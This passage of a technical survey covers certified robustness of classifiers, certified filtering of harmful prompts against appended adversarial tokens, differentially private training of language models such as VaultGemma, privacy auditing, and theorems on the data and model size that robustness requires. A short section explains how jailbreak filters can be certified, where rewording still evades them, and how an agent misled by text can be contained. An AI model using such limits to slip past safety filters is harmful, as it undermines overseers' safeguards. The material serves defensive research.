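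A patch attack can change a small area of an image in any way, as a sticker on a road sign does. In 2020, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi described a way to certify a classifier's answer against such attacks by counting votes. The classifier votes on many versions of the image, each showing only one narrow vertical band. With 224 overlapping bands 19 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them. Changing 50 votes can reduce the winning class's lead by at most 100, so a lead of more than 100 votes proves that no such patch can change the answer, wherever it is placed.

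### Text and language models

For text, the noise can be random deletion of words or tokens. Suppose the system deletes each token with probability 0.9 and an attacker inserts k tokens. All the inserted tokens disappear with probability 0.9^k, leaving a random fragment of the original text. A class that won 95% of the votes before the attack therefore keeps at least 0.95 × 0.9^k of the votes. With six insertions this bound is 50.5%, so the answer is safe, but with seven it falls to 45.4% and no longer guarantees a majority.

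Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a certificate of this kind, CERT-ED, on a language model that sorts news articles into four topics. CERT-ED covers any mix of inserted, deleted and replaced tokens, but their average-case version covers only insertions.

| Number of edits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for each article | 91.0% | 84.7% | 75.2% | 60.3% | 38.2% | 14.5% |
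| Guarantee on average | 92.0% | 66.3% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 10.3% | 4.5% |

Counting edits, like measuring pixel distance, is an unreliable way to tell how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to a film review is one edit but should change the classifier's answer, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. The method suits classifying news by topic because changing one word rarely changes the topic.

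Guaranteeing that a chatbot's reply stays identical after a few edits to the prompt would be too strict, since many different replies are acceptable. A more useful guarantee concerns a filter that detects harmful requests. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and others proposed running the filter on a prompt and on shortened versions of it, and blocking the prompt if any version is flagged. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a forbidden request, and the system checks the prompt with 0 to 20 tokens removed from the end, one of the 21 versions is the original request. The system is therefore certain to block every such attack on a request that the filter recognises by itself.

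This guarantee does not cover requests that the filter misses or that the attacker rewords. Checking more versions of a prompt also blocks more harmless prompts, and the number of checks rises steeply if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. Covering three insertions in a 100-token prompt takes 166,751 checks.

A guarantee for an agent that acts on a user's behalf can cover its actions instead of its words, for example that it will never pay an account outside an approved list. A permission checker such as Progent's can enforce this however much an attacker changes the text the agent reads. The proof then concerns the checker's code and the list, not the language model. An attacker may still be able to trick the agent into paying the wrong account on the list.

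## Training with a differential privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one record during training. Filters and unlearning deal with memorisation after it has happened, and deduplication only removes repeated text. The standard method for training with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and others introduced in 2016.

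### One private training step

An ordinary training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples, so a single example with a very large gradient can decide where the weights go. DP-SGD works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, in which each example has the same small chance of being included (Poisson sampling).
2. Compute the gradient for each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length (ℓ2 norm) is more than a limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
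4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum. The factor σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights as usual.

According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), the original method divides by the expected batch size. This avoids using the actual size, which depends on whose data is in the batch.

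Here is one step for a model with two weights and three examples, with C = 1 and σ = 1.

| | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Example 2 | (3.0, −4.0) | 5.0 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Example 3 | (1.6, 1.2) | 2.0 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Sum | (4.9, −2.4) | | (1.7, 0.2) |

If the random noise is (−0.5, 0.9), the noisy sum is (1.2, 1.1), and dividing by three gives (0.40, 0.37). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights fall by 0.040 and 0.037. Ordinary training would have raised the second weight by 0.08, almost entirely because of example 2.

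Removing example 2 would move the clipped sum from (1.7, 0.2) to (1.1, 1.0), a distance of 1, which equals the standard deviation of the noise. If an observer knew the other two examples and initially thought example 2 had a 50% chance of being in the batch, seeing the noisy sum would therefore let them guess correctly only 69% of the time whether it was there.

### Adding up the privacy spent

Each step reveals a little more about the training data, and privacy accounting is used to calculate the total. A convenient measure is μ, the distance between the two possible sums divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In the example above, μ is 1. If an observer knows which k steps would use a particular training example, the total is μ = √k/σ. With σ = 1, a hundred such steps give μ = 10, and the observer is almost never wrong about whether that training example was included.

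Choosing batches at random makes the total privacy loss much smaller, because each example is used in only a few of the steps and the observer does not know which. A program called an accountant calculates ε for a chosen δ from the noise multiplier, the sampling probability and the number of steps.

The calculation is valid only if the training program samples data the way the accountant assumes. Most programs shuffle the data and work through it in order, because that is faster than Poisson sampling. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that most implementations of DP-SGD also do this, but the ε reported for them assumes Poisson sampling. Lynn Chua and others have shown that shuffling gives weaker provable guarantees, so some published values of ε are probably too low.

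### Batch size and model size

Dividing by the batch size B leaves noise of σC/B on each weight. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this the noise-batch ratio when C = 1. In the example it is 0.33. With 300,000 examples and the same σ it would be 0.0000033, while the average gradient need not shrink if the examples' gradients point in the same direction. But larger batches take more computation, and each example takes part in more of them, so maintaining the same privacy guarantee eventually requires a larger σ. Enlarging the batch without more data or a larger ε therefore brings diminishing returns.

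A larger model receives more noise in total because each weight gets its own noise. The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it is about 32 times greater for a billion weights than for a million. Clipping still limits the length of the whole gradient to C, however many weights there are.

*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) analyses this effect within a single layer using the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. One example's gradient for a layer acts in a single direction, so clipping bounds its spectral norm at any width. Noise acts in all directions, and its spectral norm grows in proportion to √n + √m for a layer with n inputs and m outputs. That sum is 64 for a layer with 1,024 of each and 128 for one with 4,096, so making the layer four times as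 wide halves the signal-to-noise ratio.

Doubling the batch size can restore the signal-to-noise ratio if σ stays the same, but changing the learning rate cannot, because it scales the signal and the noise equally. The analysis covers training in which the noise is much larger than the signal, and it does not imply that small models are always better. A wider model can still learn more from a weak signal, and only experiments can show which width works best.

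### Scaling laws for private training

McKenna and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computation among model size, batch size and training length. They trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million weights. They tried 18 noise levels and three learning rates in runs of up to 128,000 steps.

Every run used batches of 1,024 texts, and the researchers set the noise-batch ratio directly. A privacy accountant can calculate that ratio for any combination of ε, number of people, batch size and number of steps, and the researchers could then use the measured runs to estimate the loss. They could do this for a huge number of combinations without more training runs, including some with batches of almost a million texts.

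With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. Private training uses the computation for larger batches instead of a larger model. With ε between 1 and 10, it typically needs 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight, compared with the usual 20. As ε rises, the best model gets larger and is trained with smaller batches for more steps.

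The table shows roughly where extra computation stops helping at ε = 4.

| People in the data | Operations | Weights | Batch size | Steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million | 4,100 | 1,800 | 6.65 |
| 1 million | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 23,000 | 6,500 | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 220,000 | 11,000 | 2.81 |
| 100 million | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 880,000 | 49,000 | 1.66 |
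| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 330 million | 880,000 | 110,000 | 1.23 |

Training on data from more people can make up for a stricter guarantee. Data from ten million people at ε = 64 gave a loss of 1.66, the same as data from 100 million people at ε = 4. The exchange is almost exactly the same for the smaller datasets, where ten times as many people also allow an ε 16 times smaller.

The last row probably reflects the limits of the experiments more than the effect of privacy, because raising ε from 4 to 64 with a billion people lowered the loss only from 1.23 to 1.20. The large batches also make the estimates less certain. In the fourth row, each person's data would enter about 430 batches, but the real runs never repeated a text, so the estimates fit a dataset with hundreds of texts per person better than one with a single text per person. McKenna and colleagues also found that runs with the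 same noise-batch ratio but different real batch sizes could end with different losses, and they could not fully explain why.

### VaultGemma

Google used an updated version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that it trained with differential privacy from the start and released in September 2025 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). It reused the 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles from Gemma 2's training and packed them into sequences of 1,024 tokens. The privacy unit is one sequence. Training took 100,000 steps with an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614, which gave a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

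Altogether, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per weight. This took about 3 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token. The same computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion weights at 20 tokens per weight.

δ should be far smaller than one over the number of sequences, but here it is close to that value (there are about 13 billion sequences if the tokens fill them evenly). The definition would allow whole records to be published at random, but Gaussian noise doesn't do this, so the practical risk is lower than one would expect from δ.

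The final loss was within 1% of the prediction, which is good evidence for the scaling laws at this size. The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of two non-private models.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.45% | 38.31% | 39.78% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.78% | 71.34% | 51.10% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.09% | 61.04% | 47.91% |
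| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.00% | 77.37% | 70.51% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16% | 49.28% | – |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.04% | 68.75% | 61.80% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24% | 39.75% | 6.00% |

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That is slightly generous, since GPT-2, from 2019, does clearly better on two of the six benchmarks reported for both models, while VaultGemma does clearly better on only one. VaultGemma's score on ARC-Challenge is barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

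The gap from Gemma 3 is largest on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in models asked to write Wikipedia articles from their titles. Another language model split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average share of claims that the real article supported.

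| Articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 43.2% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 27.7% |
| Science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 39.1% |
| Random older articles | 22.0% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma had probably trained on the science articles, which were created after GPT-2's training data ended, but it did no better than GPT-2. The automatic checker agreed only moderately with human judges, so small differences in score are weak evidence. Neither table isolates how much the privacy guarantee reduced performance, because the comparison models differ from VaultGemma in other ways. Gemma 3 1B is about the same size but had a newer training recipe, and Gemma 2 2B had the same data but twice as many weights.

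Sinha and colleagues also ran the usual 50-token extraction test on about a million training samples. VaultGemma never reproduced a continuation, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They detected memorisation in every non-private Gemma model they compared it with.

Finding no cases of memorisation in a million sequences is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about three in a million. If the sample was representative, that means up to nearly 40,000 of the 13 billion sequences. For a secret in a single sequence, the guarantee is stronger evidence than the test. At ε = 2, training on the sequence can make the model at most 7.4 times as likely to produce the secret, apart from δ. The test is more useful for repeated text, which the guarantee protects less well.

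Nobody seems to have published a larger privately pretrained language model since. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights, but its example of private pretraining is still VaultGemma. A Google engineer used the same example in a conference talk in June 2026 (Sinha, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*).

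### Secrets that span several sequences

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence, but a person's data or secret may appear in many. A long document fills several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Sinha and colleagues count these copies as separate privacy units.

When information appears in k sequences, the general rule multiplies ε by k and raises the allowance from δ to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). For a phone number in seven sequences, ε becomes 14, which allows a 1.2-million-fold increase in the chance of any outcome. For 13 sequences, the allowance exceeds 1, so the rule gives no protection. A calculation based directly on the noise could give a better bound, but the protection would still weaken with every copy.

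Sinha and McKenna accept this, explaining that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. Developers want a model to provide widely repeated facts such as the capital of France, but not a home address that has leaked into many sequences. Where text can be matched to its writers, they recommend making the person the privacy unit. The training program can then clip each person's combined contribution.

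A guarantee for each person suits messages or keyboard data, where a company knows who wrote what. It is much harder to provide for web pages, which rarely identify their authors reliably. It also does not cover what other people write about someone. If 50 people post the same rumour, removing any one person's posts still leaves 49 copies.

### Private fine-tuning after public pretraining

Most private training of language models starts from a model already trained on web data without privacy, and applies DP-SGD only to fine-tuning. In 2022, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini questioned whether the result should be called private. In Sinha and colleagues' account of the objection, the model may already have memorised personal details from the web, which private fine-tuning does not erase. McKenna and colleagues add that developers often collect web data without people's explicit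 consent, so it can be harmful to use even though it is public.

One reply is that private fine-tuning still protects the fine-tuning data. For example, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) fine-tunes a code-completion model on private source code. The code's owner gets a guarantee even if the original model leaks somebody else's web page. This reply is sound if the developer says which data the guarantee covers and those data were not also in the pretraining set. Ramesh and colleagues warn that such an overlap would invalidate the guarantee.

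Good results after private fine-tuning may also come more from the public data than from private learning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. On articles about AI, many of which covered products that did not exist during that training, 32.9% of the model's claims were supported before fine-tuning. The share was 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16, and 31.6% at ε = 8. The smaller differences could be due to chance, but there is little sign that the private models learned many new facts. Private fine-tuning therefore looks best suited to tasks where the model already has most of the knowledge it needs.

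Starting from VaultGemma is one way to avoid the objection. Its model card, Google's *vaultgemma 1b*, suggests fine-tuning it on sensitive medical or financial data. If that fine-tuning is also differentially private, both pretraining and fine-tuning have a guarantee, although each guarantee covers only its own privacy unit. The drawback is that VaultGemma is a much weaker model to start from.

### Proven and measured leakage

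If the true leakage is far below the proven ε, developers are adding more noise than they need. Auditors check for this by measuring how much an attack can reveal.

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) planted 3,000 canaries in a collection of Enron emails and kept 3,000 similar ones out. After fine-tuning a model on the emails, they measured how much training had raised its probability of producing each canary. The better this increase separated the planted canaries from the held-out ones, the larger the measured μ. They had a language model write the canaries with unusually random word choices, so they stood out but often still resembled emails.

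One experiment used a one-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, trained for 2,700 steps with a noise multiplier of only 1/256. The formula √k/σ gives a proven μ of about 13,000 if an email could take part in every step, or 572 if it could take part in five. Neither bound guarantees any meaningful protection. Only the new canaries gave a measured μ above 1.35, the level at which an attacker can be right 75% of the time, so an audit with any of the older kinds would have missed this much leakage.

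The proven and measured values differ so much partly because the audit is limited in what it can measure. Even if the test had correctly identified all 3,000 canaries, the estimate would have been only 7.17, so an audit of this size cannot distinguish a true μ of 10 from one of 572.

Audits of models with stronger guarantees show a smaller gap. *UniAud* (2025) reports that, for a proven ε of 4, earlier audits using only a model's outputs found an ε of about 1.3, while audits with access to its internals found about 2.2. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) increased the measured leakage of image models several times with better canaries, although the gains were less consistent at ε = 1.

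Measured leakage has risen as canaries have improved, so a low result is weak evidence that a proven bound is too loose. Mitchell and colleagues say a good audit result is necessary but often not sufficient. Some of the gap between the bound and the measured leakage is probably real, however, because the proof covers an observer who sees the noisy result of every training step, whereas most attackers see only the finished model. McKenna and colleagues also cite work in which training with ε above 1,000 still protected against data reconstruction.

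Audits can help with the privacy-unit problem too. An auditor can plant the same canary ten or thirty times to measure how well the training protects a secret that a small group shares. Repeating real private records for this purpose would put them at greater risk.

### Whether data and computation can close the gap

The guarantee itself causes part of the gap in usefulness. Suppose a model that has never seen a fact would guess it with a probability of one in a million. At ε = 2, training on k sequences that contain the fact can raise this probability to at most e^(2k) in a million, plus the allowance. Without the allowance, the limit is about 7 in a million for one sequence and 16% for six. Under the guarantee, the model can give the answer reliably only if at least seven sequences contain the fact. More data therefore helps with such a fact only if it contains the fact again.

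In practice, the noise can make the required number much higher. Ramesh and colleagues trained the original GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of them even with 60. These thresholds are specific to a small experiment, since VaultGemma answered some trivia questions at ε = 2. Larger datasets and batches can lower the thresholds by reducing the noise-batch ratio.

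Ertan and van Dijk prove that for one pass over shuffled data in M steps, the noise multiplier σ must be at least 1/√(2 ln M), or a worst-case observer can detect membership reliably. With 100,000 steps, the minimum is about 0.21. Below it, the observer can be right at least 73% of the time about both members and non-members. A similar limit holds for Poisson sampling. In their experiments, this much noise reduced model accuracy substantially. But the theorem limits σ, not σ/B, so it doesn't rule out closing the gap with much larger batches.

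The theorem also assumes an observer who sees every noisy update. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to this assumption rather than to DP-SGD. A proof that releasing only the final weights leaks much less could let developers train with less noise under the same guarantee.

The best test would be to train pairs of models that differ only in whether they use DP-SGD, at several sizes and with increasing amounts of data. Researchers could then compare each pair's accuracy on factual questions, grouped by how many training sequences contain the answer. If the gap shrank steadily for facts found in thousands of sequences, more data and computation could eventually close it for those facts. If it stayed the same as the data and batches grew a hundredfold, private training would need better algorithms or tighter privacy proofs. In either case, the gap should remain for facts found in only one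 or two sequences.

The comparison should also include an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation. Even if VaultGemma caught up with other one-billion-weight models, it might still be far behind a 50-billion-weight model trained with that computation.

If the privacy unit is a person, the number of people may limit training before computing power does. McKenna and colleagues suggest that optimally training a model with one billion weights, at an ε of about 10, could take data from a billion people, and the world has fewer than ten billion.

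## Theorems on the data and parameters that robustness needs

Attacks and certificates test one network at a time, whereas theorems establish limits on what any classifier, learning algorithm or network of a given size can achieve when the data meet certain assumptions.

### Errors in high-dimensional spaces

A cap around the North Pole that covers 1% of a globe is on average about 79 degrees from a random point. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface is on average only about 6 degrees away. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so in d dimensions a typical coordinate is about 1/√d, or 0.045 when d = 500. A random point's height above the equator follows a bell curve with that standard deviation. The top 1% therefore starts at a height of 2.33 × 0.045 ≈ 0.104, close to the equator, where nearly all the other points are. Mathematicians call this effect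 concentration of measure.

An isoperimetric inequality implies that, of all sets covering a given share of a sphere, a cap is the furthest on average from the sphere's other points. A classifier with a given error rate is therefore most robust when its errors form a cap. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) applied this to the task of telling apart two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. For any classifier, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate)/√d in d dimensions. At a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, this bound is 0.104, while two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart. Doubling the bound would require an error rate below two in a million.

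Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points from the 500-dimensional spheres. It made no errors on 20 million new points, yet an attack found errors at an average distance of only 0.18. The theorem does not make such errors inevitable, because a classifier with no errors has no adversarial examples. A network whose design suited the task learned to separate the spheres perfectly with unlimited training data, but not with a million examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs features that allow a nearly perfect robust classifier on this task.

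Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images with d colour values between 0 and 1. Take a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images. The other answers then cover at least half of the space, and nearly every point is close to a set that large. The share of the class's images that the classifier gets wrong, or that have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance r, is at least

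1 − U · e^(−2πr²) / (2πr).

U measures how concentrated the class is, and equals 1 if its images are spread evenly over all possible images. In that case, all but 0.03% of the images are misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1, at any resolution.

Real images are much less spread out than that. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image stays within half of its range. U is then at least 2³⁰⁷², and the theorem gives no guarantee for r below about 18. A standard attack that changes each value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of only 1.74. Photographs are probably even more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

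Gilmer and colleagues checked how much the geometry matters for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They constructed an error set that contained 1% of the images but was 6.59 away from a typical image. An ordinary trained network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away from a typical image. The geometry of the digits therefore allows much more robust networks.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that high resolution does not in itself make classifiers more vulnerable. Replacing every pixel of a digit with a two-by-two block doubles all ℓ2 distances, including the smallest change that can fool every classifier. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks trained on digits enlarged to about the same number of pixel values. They attribute this partly to the greater variety of the photographs. Nobody can calculate U for photographs,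 so the theorem can't show how much of the CIFAR-10 networks' vulnerability is unavoidable.

Applying the argument to noisy images avoids this difficulty. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses an isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise, which holds however photographs are distributed. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction q of an image's noisy copies, at least half of the copies are within σΦ⁻¹(1 − q) of an error. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, that distance is 0.23, while the noise itself has a norm of about 5.5 on a 32-by-32 image. Randomised smoothing uses the same inequality in the other direction, to prove robustness from a low error rate in noise.

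Other theorems make assumptions about the network instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies networks with random weights and cites similar results for trained two-layer networks.

### How many examples robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. In the paper's model, each input is a list of d numbers. Inputs from one class are centred on θ and those from the other on −θ, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each number.

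Suppose d = 10,000, every number in θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 6. A single number in an example gives almost no information about the class, but all 10,000 together are enough to identify it. The learner flips the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The table shows the approximate error rates if an attacker may change each number in an example by up to 0.25.

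| Training examples | Errors without an attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 72% |
| 2 | below 0.01% | 31% |
| 5 | below 0.01% | 0.6% |

With one training example, the weights are mostly noise. On an ordinary input, most of this noise cancels, and the correct class wins by about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3,650. An attacker who knows the weights can make the noise add up instead, shifting the score by about 12,100, which is enough to flip most answers.

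Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. The attack becomes harmless once n is around ε²σ², where σ is the noise level in the data and ε is the most the attacker may change each number in an input. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4) for inputs of d numbers, which is the most noise that still allows ordinary accuracy from one example. Robust accuracy then takes about ε²√d examples, so at the same ε, inputs with 16 times as many numbers need four times as many examples.

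No other learning algorithm can do much better. With n examples, the best estimate of each number in θ is typically only about √n/σ in size. If all of these estimates are smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract them from the input and remove all the information the learner could use to tell the classes apart, so it can only guess. This happens whenever n is below about ε²√d/log d, however much computation the learner uses.

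The result depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs made only of 1s and −1s, where one example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. Linear classifiers need many more for robust accuracy. But rounding each number back to 1 or −1 before classifying removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is then enough for robust accuracy too. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding step to an MNIST network gave it close to the best known robustness at a radius of 0.1. Rounding fails as a defence for data such as photographs, where many values are close to the rounding threshold.

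Some evidence suggests that a shortage of data matters for photographs too. In an experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on nearly all of its training images but on only 47% of new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues later improved robust accuracy by training on up to 100 million synthetic images. These results fit the theorem, but the theorem doesn't give the number of photographs needed, because it applies to data drawn from two Gaussian distributions.

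### The law of robustness

Robustness may also require a larger network. Suppose the training labels are numbers between −1 and 1 that are partly random. Even the best possible predictor then has some average squared error on new data, called the noise level. A model whose training error is below the noise level by a margin ε must have fitted some of the randomness. (This ε is unrelated to the perturbation radius.) Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that such a model must satisfy

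Lip(f) ≳ ε√(nd/p),

where Lip(f) is its Lipschitz constant, n is the number of examples, d is their dimension and p is the number of weights. The symbol ≳ leaves out constants and logarithms. The theorem assumes that the weights are not extremely large and that the inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, concentrate as they do on a sphere.

The proof counts functions. In outline, for labels that are random choices between 1 and −1:

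1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L. Because of concentration, it is almost constant over most inputs, so it can't be near 1 on a sizeable share of them and near −1 on another. One of the two values has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). To fit the data, about half of the n examples must fall in that rare region, which has a probability of about e^(−nd/L²).
2. Round every weight to one of K values, close enough together that rounding barely changes the function. This leaves at most K^p functions to consider.
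3. The chance that any of them fits the data is at most about K^p · e^(−nd/L²). This is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/(p ln K)).

About n weights are normally enough to fit the labels of n training points in d dimensions, but a network of that size needs a Lipschitz constant of around √d. Keeping the constant near 1 requires about nd weights, which are enough in principle because a model can store each training point and place a smooth bump around it. Bubeck and Sellke also show that compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid the bound.

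ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million images with 150,528 colour values each, so nd is about 2 × 10¹¹. The largest LipNeXt has about a hundredth that many weights. But photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, and the law may hold with this smaller effective dimension in place of d. Bubeck and Sellke, who use the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images, suggest an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than d and also cite an estimate of about 40.

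| Dimension | nd for 1.28 million images | nd for 14 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 × 10¹² |
| 1,500 | 1.9 × 10⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 40 | 5.1 × 10⁷ | 5.6 × 10⁸ |

Depending on the dimension, LipNeXt's two billion weights are far too few, about right or far more than enough.

The target for the Lipschitz constant matters just as much. The law applies to inputs with a length of about 1. If pixel values have a typical spread of a quarter of the brightness range, scaling ImageNet images to match means dividing them by roughly 100, which multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 100. LipNeXt's constant of 1 then becomes about 100, for which the formula requires only nd/100², or about 20 million weights, even with the full dimension. Guaranteeing an ℓ2 radius of 12, large enough to cover every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value, would take about 3 billion. These rough figures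 leave out constants and logarithms, but they show that 2 × 10¹¹ weights are needed only for a very strong kind of robustness.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Madry's experiments on the 60,000 MNIST images. If the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a robust network needs one million to ten million weights. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about three million. The prediction is roughly the right size, but the range of plausible dimensions is too wide for a strict test.

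### The 2026 proof for two-layer networks

Sébastien Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj first conjectured the law for networks with one hidden layer of m neurons. Such a network has about md weights, so the bound becomes √(n/m). Their conjecture allows weights of any size, but the counting proof doesn't cover this case because unbounded weights have infinitely many rounded values to count.

In July 2026, Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture up to one logarithm for piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. For a ReLU network and inputs from a sphere or a Gaussian distribution,

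Lip(f) ≥ c · ε · √( n / ((m + 1) · log(C(m + 1)nd/ε)) ),

where c and C are constants. With 1,000 neurons and ImageNet's n and d, the logarithm is about 33, which makes the bound about six times weaker than the conjecture.

The key step shows that huge weights either cancel completely or make the function steep. Each ReLU neuron bends the function along a hyperplane, the flat surface where the neuron switches on. If several neurons share a hyperplane, Shmalo merges them into one. Each remaining hyperplane then has a point that lies on none of the others. Near that point every other neuron is linear, so crossing the hyperplane changes the slope only by this neuron's contribution, α. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L lies between −L and L, so α can't exceed 2L.

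For example, 1,000,000 · ReLU(x) − 1,000,000 · ReLU(x − 0.001) has two huge weights of opposite sign. It is flat except between 0 and 0.001, where its slope is a million. A smooth function therefore has a description with bounded weights, even if the original weights were enormous, and the counting argument works again.

Once a network has a third layer, the law fails unless the weights are bounded. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that fit noisy data far more smoothly than the law allows. A large weight in one layer can amplify tiny differences between weights in another, so a few weights can encode a great deal of information in their digits. The number of parameters, p, then no longer limits how many different functions the networks can represent.

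No one yet knows whether the logarithm is necessary. The conjecture also remains open for most networks with smooth activations, which have no kinks. Two neurons with smooth activations can have huge opposite weights and still add up to a function that changes slowly, so the key step of the proof fails.

It is also unknown whether networks with far fewer neurons than examples can be as smooth as the bound allows. In a small test with n = 192 examples, Shmalo's trained networks had Lipschitz constants of 5.5 with m = 24 neurons and 4.8 with m = 384, while √(n/m) was 2.8 and 0.7. Smoother solutions may exist that training did not find. For well-separated inputs with any labels, Shmalo constructs a network of 2n neurons that fits the data with a Lipschitz constant below 5.

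### Other data and classifiers

The law's assumption about concentration is hard to check for real data. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang removed it for inputs within a bounded region, but their bounds are much weaker. One is about ε√(n/p), which lacks the factor of d inside the root. The other grows as n^(1/d) and doesn't depend on the number of weights. For 1.28 million examples, n^(1/d) is only 1.4 even when d is 40.

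*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The original bound still holds if the number of weights, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most 61n. But the law is most interesting for networks with about nd weights, far above this limit. Above the limit, Peter's bound falls faster as the network grows, and a network may need only about n√d weights, rather than nd, to reach a constant near 1. For ImageNet, that is 5 × 10⁸ weights rather than 2 × 10¹¹. Peter proves that this weaker bound is essentially the best possible for some distributions when the network is large enough compared with the dataset.

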